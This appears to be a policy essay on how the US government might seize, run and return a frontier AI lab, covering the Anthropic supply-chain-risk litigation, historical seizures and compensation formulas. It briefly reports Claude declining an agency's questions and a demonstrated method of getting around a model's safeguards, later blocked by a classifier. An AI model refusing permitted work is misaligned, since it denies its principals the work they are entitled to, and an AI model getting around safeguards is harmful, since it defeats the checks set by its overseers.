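Hegseth instead cut Anthropic out of the Pentagon's business. On March 3 he designated the company a supply-chain risk under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers military procurement, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers federal purchasing generally. The designations let the department stop its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work. Rozenshtein had already noted the contradiction between calling a company a security risk and claiming that its technology was so essential that the government had to compel access to it.

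Anthropic sued in two courts because each law must be challenged by a different route. On August 27 a federal judge in northern California ruled for the company on the military procurement law. The judge called the supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). The court issued a permanent injunction against it.

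On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The two courts worked from the same facts but differed mainly because the military procurement law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system, while the 2018 act covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" it.

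Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority accepted the government's evidence of two incidents. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had claimed that its terms of use ruled out one potential military operation. The department feared that a refusal during a real operation could lead to deaths. The majority found this fear reasonable, whether or not the company meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read the 2018 act as also requiring malicious intent.

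The most doubtful part of the majority's opinion was its treatment of speech. It found "no causal connection" between the designation and Anthropic's public statements about AI, and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. The California judge had reached the opposite conclusion on the same record. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority also excused the lack of a prior hearing, partly because the Iran war had begun within days of the dispute. The firm pointed out that the government had kept using Claude after the designation.

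Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision on the request had been reported by early December, so one designation was still in force and an injunction blocked the other.

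The Anthropic ruling bears on how judges might treat a seizure, though the case did not involve one. The majority resolved unclear wording in the government's favor because national security was at stake. In the tariff case, the Supreme Court read an emergency law narrowly. A lab that challenged a seizure under section 18 would want a court to follow the tariff case, and the government would cite the Anthropic ruling.

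Excluding a company is also much cheaper for the government than possessing it, because the government owes rent to an owner whose plant it takes but ordinarily owes nothing to a supplier that loses a customer. Anthropic claims the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a report in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. No court has set a figure. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19.

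### What the government did instead of seizing a lab

As of early December 2026, no known order required the federal government to operate an AI company, and no known bill would have had it take possession of one and run it. A bill for partial public ownership was pending in Congress.

The administration has relied mostly on agreement. On September 29 Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord's measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, as largely voluntary. Trump has called for "self-policing" by the industry. Breaking the accord would not give the government the right to take possession of a company's plant, as refusing a section 18 order would.

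On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported that month. The appointment put Clayton in charge of coordinating the government's dealings with the labs, but it could not give him the power to seize one, because a president can delegate only the powers he has.

The proposal in Congress closest to a takeover would make certain AI companies transfer half their equity to a government-managed fund, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026), which also reports a congressional warning that the plan could face constitutional challenges. The shares would give the fund a great deal of influence, and the government would hold them permanently, but the companies would keep running their own laboratories. In emergency operation, the government runs the facilities temporarily and the owners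 keep their shares.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a stricter bill in September, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that it would permanently ban systems that outperform people at most intellectual tasks and pause some less capable ones until a new federal department could license them. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous model from the internet, change it or disable it. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

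Most of that bill is regulation, because the owners would stay in possession and carry out the department's orders. Its forfeiture provision goes further, because a company that broke the law could lose intellectual property and other assets connected with the violation, and the government would not have to return them when an emergency ended. Both versions of the bill were still in committee in late November.

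Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take over in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, and describes a range of AI proposals. One group of business leaders wants the government to be able to halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk, and House members are reworking a bill on incident reports and audits. Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back. Overriding his veto would take 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes if every member voted, so a new seizure law would need either his support or many Republican votes.

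## How emergency operation of an AI lab could end

The United States government has never run a frontier AI lab, so it has never given one back. The rest of this section is inference from the seizures of 1917 to 1952, except where a named writer makes a point about AI.

Recent writing on government control of AI deals mostly with how it would begin. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists past nationalizations and their relevance to AI among its open questions. *The Law of Stop* (2026), by the law professor Oren Perez, is closer to the subject. It compares forty AI laws and policy documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping an AI system, and none fully explains when a stopped system can start again.

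Earlier seizures ended in six ways, and some combined two of them:

| How control ended | Earlier case | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | Railroads, March 1, 1920 | A president who set a date and kept it |
| Condition met | Railroads, 1944, 1948 and 1952 | An event that both sides could recognize, such as a wage agreement |
| Lapsed statute | Soft-coal mines, June 30, 1947 | A power with an expiry date that Congress did not extend |
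| Court order | Steel mills, June 2, 1952 | Owners who sued, and a government still in possession when the court ruled |
| Negotiated law | Railroads, Transportation Act of 1920 | A majority in Congress and terms the owners would tolerate |
| Change of owner | American Marconi's radio stations, 1919–20 | A buyer the government trusted and owners under pressure to sell |

### Dates and expiring laws

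If a president sets a date for ending federal operation, nobody has to agree that the emergency is over. President Wilson postponed the return of the railroads to their owners once, by two months, and then kept to the new date. A president could also set a date for returning an AI lab, and its staff, customers and suppliers would know how long they had to wait.

A president who set a date for returning an AI lab could later postpone it. If he had taken the lab because he feared what its models could do, every stronger model would give him a new reason to wait. Congress could prevent this by writing a calendar date into law. The 1918 railroad law instead let federal control last until 21 months after ratification of the peace treaty, which the Senate then rejected. A law that required the government to return a lab after an international agreement on AI would have the same flaw.

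Federal operation of the soft-coal mines had a real deadline, and when it came the government gave up the mines without a settlement. The two laws most likely to support government possession of an AI lab, section 18 of the Selective Service Act and the wartime procurement statute, have no expiry date.

The Defense Production Act does have an expiry date, and the government could use it for a looser kind of control. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that the act lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. He could use it to reserve the computing power needed for large training runs, so that only a government project had access. Private labs would keep their offices and staff but could not train new frontier models, which would be close to nationalization. This control would end if Congress let the act lapse, but Congress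 has done so only twice in the past forty years, so the labs could not count on it.

Congress might also try to end control by refusing to fund it, but that would work only if the government needed appropriations to run the lab. In many seizures of the 1940s the companies paid their own bills, and a successful lab probably could too. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, and a lab in that position could run for years without an appropriation.

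### Conditions that officials could recognize

Most seizures in labor disputes ended when the two sides settled. A settlement was easy to recognize, and both owners and workers had reasons to want one. The 60-day rule of 1943 added a measurable test, the recovery of a plant's output. Whether a lab could meet such a condition would depend on why the government had seized it.

If the government took over a lab for refusing a military order, it could leave once the lab filled the order or the military found another supplier. Finding another supplier might not take long. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models since its dispute with the company over military use. But the government does not always leave when it stops needing the product. The Army kept the S. A. Woods plant after finding cheaper shells elsewhere, because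 returning it would have rewarded the owners for defying a labor ruling.

A fear about what a model can do is harder to turn into a condition for ending federal control. The closest real case, which Perez describes, did end. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Officials pointed to a demonstrated way around the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1.

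The government never took possession of Anthropic during those 19 days. It also had a narrow objection, to one method of getting around the safeguards, which the company could fix and officials could check. Broader fears might offer nothing to fix. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* names four events that could push the United States toward taking over a lab. The conditions for return below are inferences from them:

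| Event that leads to control | Possible condition for return | Could the lab meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes dangerously good at hacking, biology or AI research | Its safeguards pass agreed tests | Perhaps for that model, but the next one would reopen the question |
| Officials learn too late about a major training run or release | Regular reports, and inspectors inside the lab | Yes, probably within months |
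| The military comes to depend on the lab's models | A long-term contract or a second supplier | Yes, if the two sides can agree on terms |
| China makes a breakthrough | The United States regains a safe lead | Not alone, and nobody has defined a safe lead |

The first of these conditions also needs a reliable test. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), nobody knows how to measure whether an AI system could drive dangerous AI development by itself. Without such a measure, a lab could not prove that it was safe to return to its owners, and a cautious official could always find a reason to keep control.

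Who judges whether the condition has been met would matter as much as the condition itself. In 1943 the secretary of war decided when a plant had recovered, and in 1952 Truman left the return of the steel mills to his commerce secretary. Officials who ran a lab would also control the evidence about its models and could classify some of it. An outside panel with access to the models would make the judgment easier to trust. During the Fable dispute, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

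### Court orders

The steel companies got their mills back because Truman had seized them without a statute. A lab seized the same way would have a reasonable chance in court, although the president could argue that Congress had provided no procedure for an AI emergency. If the government instead seized the lab under section 18 after it refused a valid order, the owners would probably win only money.

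A quick court ruling would matter more than it did in 1952. If the case took as long as the 2026 tariff challenge, a lab could lose most of its customers before it won.

Owners who formally agree to government control would find it harder to challenge it in court. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* makes this point about the chipmaker Intel, which agreed in 2025 to give the government a 9.9 percent stake. A company that has just signed such a deal is unlikely to sue over it, even if it signed under pressure.

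### A negotiated law

If Congress wrote a law to return a lab to private control, it would have to decide what the lab could do afterward. The Cairo Review essay predicts that the United States will prefer labs to stay private but accept security clearances, mandatory reports and government priority in a crisis. The Transportation Act of 1920 similarly combined private ownership with much tighter federal rules.

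The railroads' bargain had two advantages that a lab might lack. Nearly every large line was under federal control, so the owners mostly wanted the same things, and the date Wilson set for returning the lines forced Congress to finish its legislation. If the government seized only one lab, competitors might welcome strict rules on it, and its owners, falling further behind every month, might accept almost any terms to get it back.

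Such terms could last a long time. Winter and Bullock (2026) warn in *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, that changing a regulatory system after choosing it can be difficult and costly. The evidence from the railroads is mixed, because Congress dropped the Railroad Labor Board and recapture but kept federal control of mergers and closures.

### A new owner

In 1919 Navy officers wanted to end British influence over American Marconi, and General Electric bought out the British owners while the Navy still ran the stations. A government that distrusted a lab's owners might also look for a buyer. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reported in late October that some investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The few companies that could afford that price are mostly large technology firms, and antitrust law might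 prevent them from buying a competitor. Government possession would lower what a buyer would pay, since nobody would know when the buyer would get the lab.

The government could instead become the owner, and would then need a buyer before it could leave. Lawfare's history of such holdings includes some quick exits. The government received warrants, or rights to buy stock, when it rescued Chrysler in 1980, and sold them at a profit in 1983. It also sold the stakes in banks and carmakers that it took during the 2008–2009 financial crisis under a law with an end date. But it took over the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008 and still held them about seventeen years later, when Trump said he wanted to make them private again.

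Property that the government builds for itself may never have a private owner. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* recounts how Wilson began a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make an ingredient of explosives. Henry Ford bid for them in 1921, but Congress rejected his offer and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. Data centers that the government built while running a lab would be more like Muscle Shoals than the railroads, because no earlier owner could ask for them back.

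### What the government could hand back

When the government returned the railroads in 1920, their track and stations were where it had found them, and their missing cars were still somewhere on American rails. The steel mills also stayed in place, but a lab's most valuable parts are easier to move.

The government could not force researchers to stay. Under the 1943 act, a worker at a seized plant who simply stopped working committed no crime, and in 1946 the Senate blocked Truman's plan to draft strikers. The blogger jhallard, drawing on a few years of technical work at a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that a handful of people can make the difference between a leading lab and an average one. California does not enforce noncompete agreements, and many of these people are rich enough to resign on principle.

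Hallard uses an imagined case to explain how coercion could cost a lab its lead:

- The government makes the lab retrain its model without restrictions that the staff believe in. They finish the job, but it takes twice as long as usual.
- Three or four senior researchers leave within a month. Reorganizing their teams delays other projects.
- Investors lower their valuation of the company, which then struggles to pay for computing power it has already ordered.
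- The government guarantees the company's commitments and demands seats on its board. By then the best models come from other labs.

The last step resembles Dixon's worry that five more years of federal control would leave the railroads too deep in debt to the government to stay private.

Hallard presents his case as a thought experiment and expects many of its details to be wrong. He thought a public fight with the government and the loss of senior staff would be enough to frighten investors, but later events count against this. Anthropic had such a fight in February 2026, and the Pentagon excluded it from military work, yet it raised $81.3 billion in November. But the government never took possession of Anthropic or forced it to retrain a model, so the more serious steps remain untested.

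He also argues that the researchers' power may not last, because every frontier lab is trying to automate its research. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable people is hard to coerce, but one with 15 executives and largely automated research would be more like an ordinary defense contractor. It would also be easier to return to its owners, since fewer people would have to come back.

Model weights are computer files, so the government could return a lab and keep copies of its models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that weights can spread around the world within hours. *The Closing Window* argues that nobody could verify that a dangerous model had been deleted. Even if officials promised that they had erased every copy, the owners could not be sure that they alone had the model.

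The owners might demand payment for that loss. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has made a related argument against a California law that requires developers to publish information about their training data. According to Lawfare, it claimed that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation. If the government had seized the lab because a model was dangerous, returning the whole lab would put that model back in private hands.

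Much of the lab's computing power would belong to other companies. Dina (2026), in *We must pay Google the difference*, reports that Anthropic has $518 billion in computing commitments that it largely cannot cancel. Computing and infrastructure cost it $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55 percent of its revenue. A government running the lab would have to keep paying or risk losing the capacity to other customers. When the government returned the railroads, they also owed money for equipment it had ordered, but they had the equipment.

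### Twenty-six months without the lead

Federal control of the railroads lasted 26 months. Hallard thinks an AI system the government obtained by force would fall behind the best commercial models within three months. Within a year, it might trail what skilled hobbyists could run on their own machines. By his estimate, a lab that stopped training for 26 months would come back with a model nearly two years out of date.

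If the government took every American lab at once, none would fall behind the others, but foreign competitors would catch up. Hallard put the American lead over Chinese labs at about seven months in early 2026, which is just over a quarter of the time the government held the railroads. A short seizure would do far less damage. The Army returned the North American Aviation plant after 23 days, and a lab returned that quickly, with its staff, might lose little.

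The government could also keep training new models while it ran the lab. It would then have to decide who owned them and who paid for them. Under the railroad rules, a company kept the improvements the government made to its property but owed their cost. Under the same rules, a lab might owe billions of dollars for a model that its owners had not chosen to build. If the government kept the new model instead, the owners would get back only the older models.

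### What the owners would be paid

The standard return of 1918, an average of income over three base years, suited companies whose earnings changed slowly. For a railroad whose income rose steadily from $8 million to $12 million over those years, the average was 83 percent of the latest year's income. If a lab's yearly income went from 1 to 9 to 65, the average would be 25, or 38 percent of the latest year's. If the lab kept bringing in 65 a year under the government, the owners would receive 25 and the Treasury would keep 40.

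Some labs have grown this fast. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue was approaching $47 billion in May, about 47 times its level in early 2025. That figure is a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is much higher than actual revenue for the past year. Based on numbers in Financial Express, Anthropic's revenue in the year to June 30, 2026 was about $19.7 billion. Its average over the three years to that date was about $7.1 billion, or 36 percent of the latest year. The owners would argue for the run rate, which is more than six times the average the Treasury would argue for.

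In 1918, however, Congress based compensation on operating income rather than revenue, and Anthropic's operating income has been negative. The company had operating losses of $551 million in 2023, about $3 billion in 2024 and $8.1 billion in 2025, when it also paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit. Its operating loss averaged about $4 billion a year over the three years to June 2026. Under the 1918 formula, the owners would receive nothing. The president could offer a different amount where the average was plainly unfair, so the owners' compensation would depend almost entirely on that exception.

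Net income, which Britain used for its railways in the First World War, would be a worse basis for compensation. Anthropic had a net loss of $42 billion in 2025. It lost another $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). Nearly all of the second loss came from a $72.4 billion accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. The charge grew because the company had become more valuable. Under a net-income rule, the company's owners would be paid less the faster its value rose.

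Market value would reflect the profits that owners hope for, but it is unstable. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in late October, down from roughly $2 trillion a week earlier. If the government paid 6 percent, about the fair return that Congress allowed the railroads in 1920, the yearly rent would have fallen from $120 billion to $90 billion in that week. Both amounts are several times the company's revenue for the year. Rumors of a seizure would probably lower the value further, so the law would need to use the value from a date before the rumors began.

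The government could also compensate the owners for the losses the seizure caused. Justice Reed took this approach in the *Pewee* coal case, and it would fit a lab that was losing money anyway. But the main loss might be the lab's position among its competitors, which would show up only after the government returned the lab. The slowdown that Hallard predicts would be as hard to measure as the "inefficiency of labor" that the railroads' owners claimed after 1920.

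| Basis for a yearly payment | Anthropic, using 2026 figures | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Operating income, three-year average | A loss of about $4 billion | The owners get nothing |
| Revenue, three-year average | $7.1 billion | Lags far behind growth and ignores costs |
| Revenue, latest year | $19.7 billion | Ignores costs |
| 6 percent of market value | $90–120 billion | Depends on the week |
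| Owners' actual loss | Unknown | Requires a guess about how the lab would have done |

No single basis in the table looks workable. Since the Kimball laundry case, the constitutional standard has been the rent a tenant would probably pay in a free bargain, but there is no market in renting whole frontier labs. The most useful part of the 1918 law may therefore be its procedure, which let the government pay a railroad up to 90 percent of its estimated compensation while referees and a court worked out the rest.

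### Proposals for public ownership

Most proposals for government control in 2026 were for lasting ownership, so they made no provision for returning control to private owners. On June 2, Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on the largest AI companies, equal to half of their stock. A public fund would hold the shares, with votes and seats on the companies' boards. Three days later, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which he described as a partnership with the public. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had privately suggested a government stake before either of them spoke. In July he was proposing that the leading AI companies each give the government 5 percent of their stock, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

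A 5 percent share of OpenAI would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to figures quoted in Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026). Masnick saw such stakes as payment to avoid attacks by Trump and asked who would bear the loss if AI companies fell in value. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. In *National Security and the New Command Economy*, Eichensehr and Deeks (2026) call the administration's stakes in other companies a sharp break with American practice and "occasionally illegal".

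Sanders's bill raises the question of compensation more directly, because it would not require the companies' consent. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) argued that the plan would violate the Takings Clause. Sanders calls the transfer a tax, and the case could depend on whether a court agrees. If the transfer were a taking, half of Anthropic alone would have cost the government $750 billion at the October valuation.

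In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose public ownership of the labs only if they fail. They argue that the labs may never earn a lasting profit because frontier models lose their value within months and free competitors are close behind. If the labs failed, the government would turn their research teams into national laboratories and run their data centers like public utilities. Taking over a failed company would cost less than seizing a healthy one, and the government would not need to earn a return.

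Staffing is the weak point of Schneier and Sanders's proposal. They see the labs' scientists as much of what is worth saving, but they would cut pay to civil service levels and let anyone who objected leave. That might work if private labs could no longer afford high salaries. If even one still could, the government might take over an organization just as its best people left. November's share sale also shows that investors have not rejected Anthropic so far.

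The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to take the labs and pay their owners nothing. He treats control of such a dangerous technology as a question of who governs, and suggests using the Defense Production Act. But that act has not allowed general seizure of property since 1953, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it takes. Ackerman acknowledged in an earlier Forever Wars piece, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, that the 1952 steel ruling limits what a president can do under the act.

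Adam Thierer opposes all of these plans in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He objects to both outright ownership and "soft" nationalization through equity stakes because officials would choose which companies and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. His argument is stronger against permanent ownership or a seizure with no clear end than against a brief takeover like that of the telephone system, which the government ran for only a year. AT&T emerged with its network intact and higher long-distance rates.

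### Terms to write at the takeover

The federal laws of 1918 and 1943 contained many of the terms that a lab's owners would need. But both laws left gaps that delayed the return of property or caused disputes, and neither dealt with property that officials could copy.

| Term | Rule in 1918 or 1943 | What a lab would need |
|---|---|---|
| Last day of control | 1918: 21 months after ratification of peace | A calendar date that only Congress could extend |
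| Earlier return | 1943: within 60 days after output recovered | A test based on the reason for the seizure, and a judge other than the agency in possession |
| Payment | 1918: three-year average of operating income | A different basis, with the same advance payments and referees |
| State of the property | 1918: "substantially as good repair" | A first-day list of models, data and computing contracts, and a minimum budget for training |
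| Copies | None | Rules on which copies the government may keep, for what use and at what price |
| Things made under control | 1918: the company pays for improvements | A choice for the owners to buy new models or leave them with the government |
| Staff | 1943: existing wages and conditions continue | Protection for pay in shares as well, and for people who leave and want to return |
| Disputes | 1918: Court of Claims, for money | A fast route to a court that can order the return itself |

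Some of these terms would conflict. For example, a minimum training budget would protect the owners' position, but it would make no sense if the government had seized the lab to stop it from training models. The owners would then need a larger payment, because they would get back a weaker company.

Congress wrote the railroads' terms almost three months after Wilson took them over, and the standard contract was not ready until late October 1918. The railroads lost little by waiting because their track was still there. On Hallard's estimate, a leading model would be out of date before a lab's owners had any terms, and officials could copy the weights on the first day. Winter and Bullock argue that governments should start before an emergency because they need years to hire experts and design workable powers over AI. Congress could prepare for a lab's return to its owners in the same way, by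 adding an end date, a payment procedure and rules on copies to section 18 now, while the government controls no lab.
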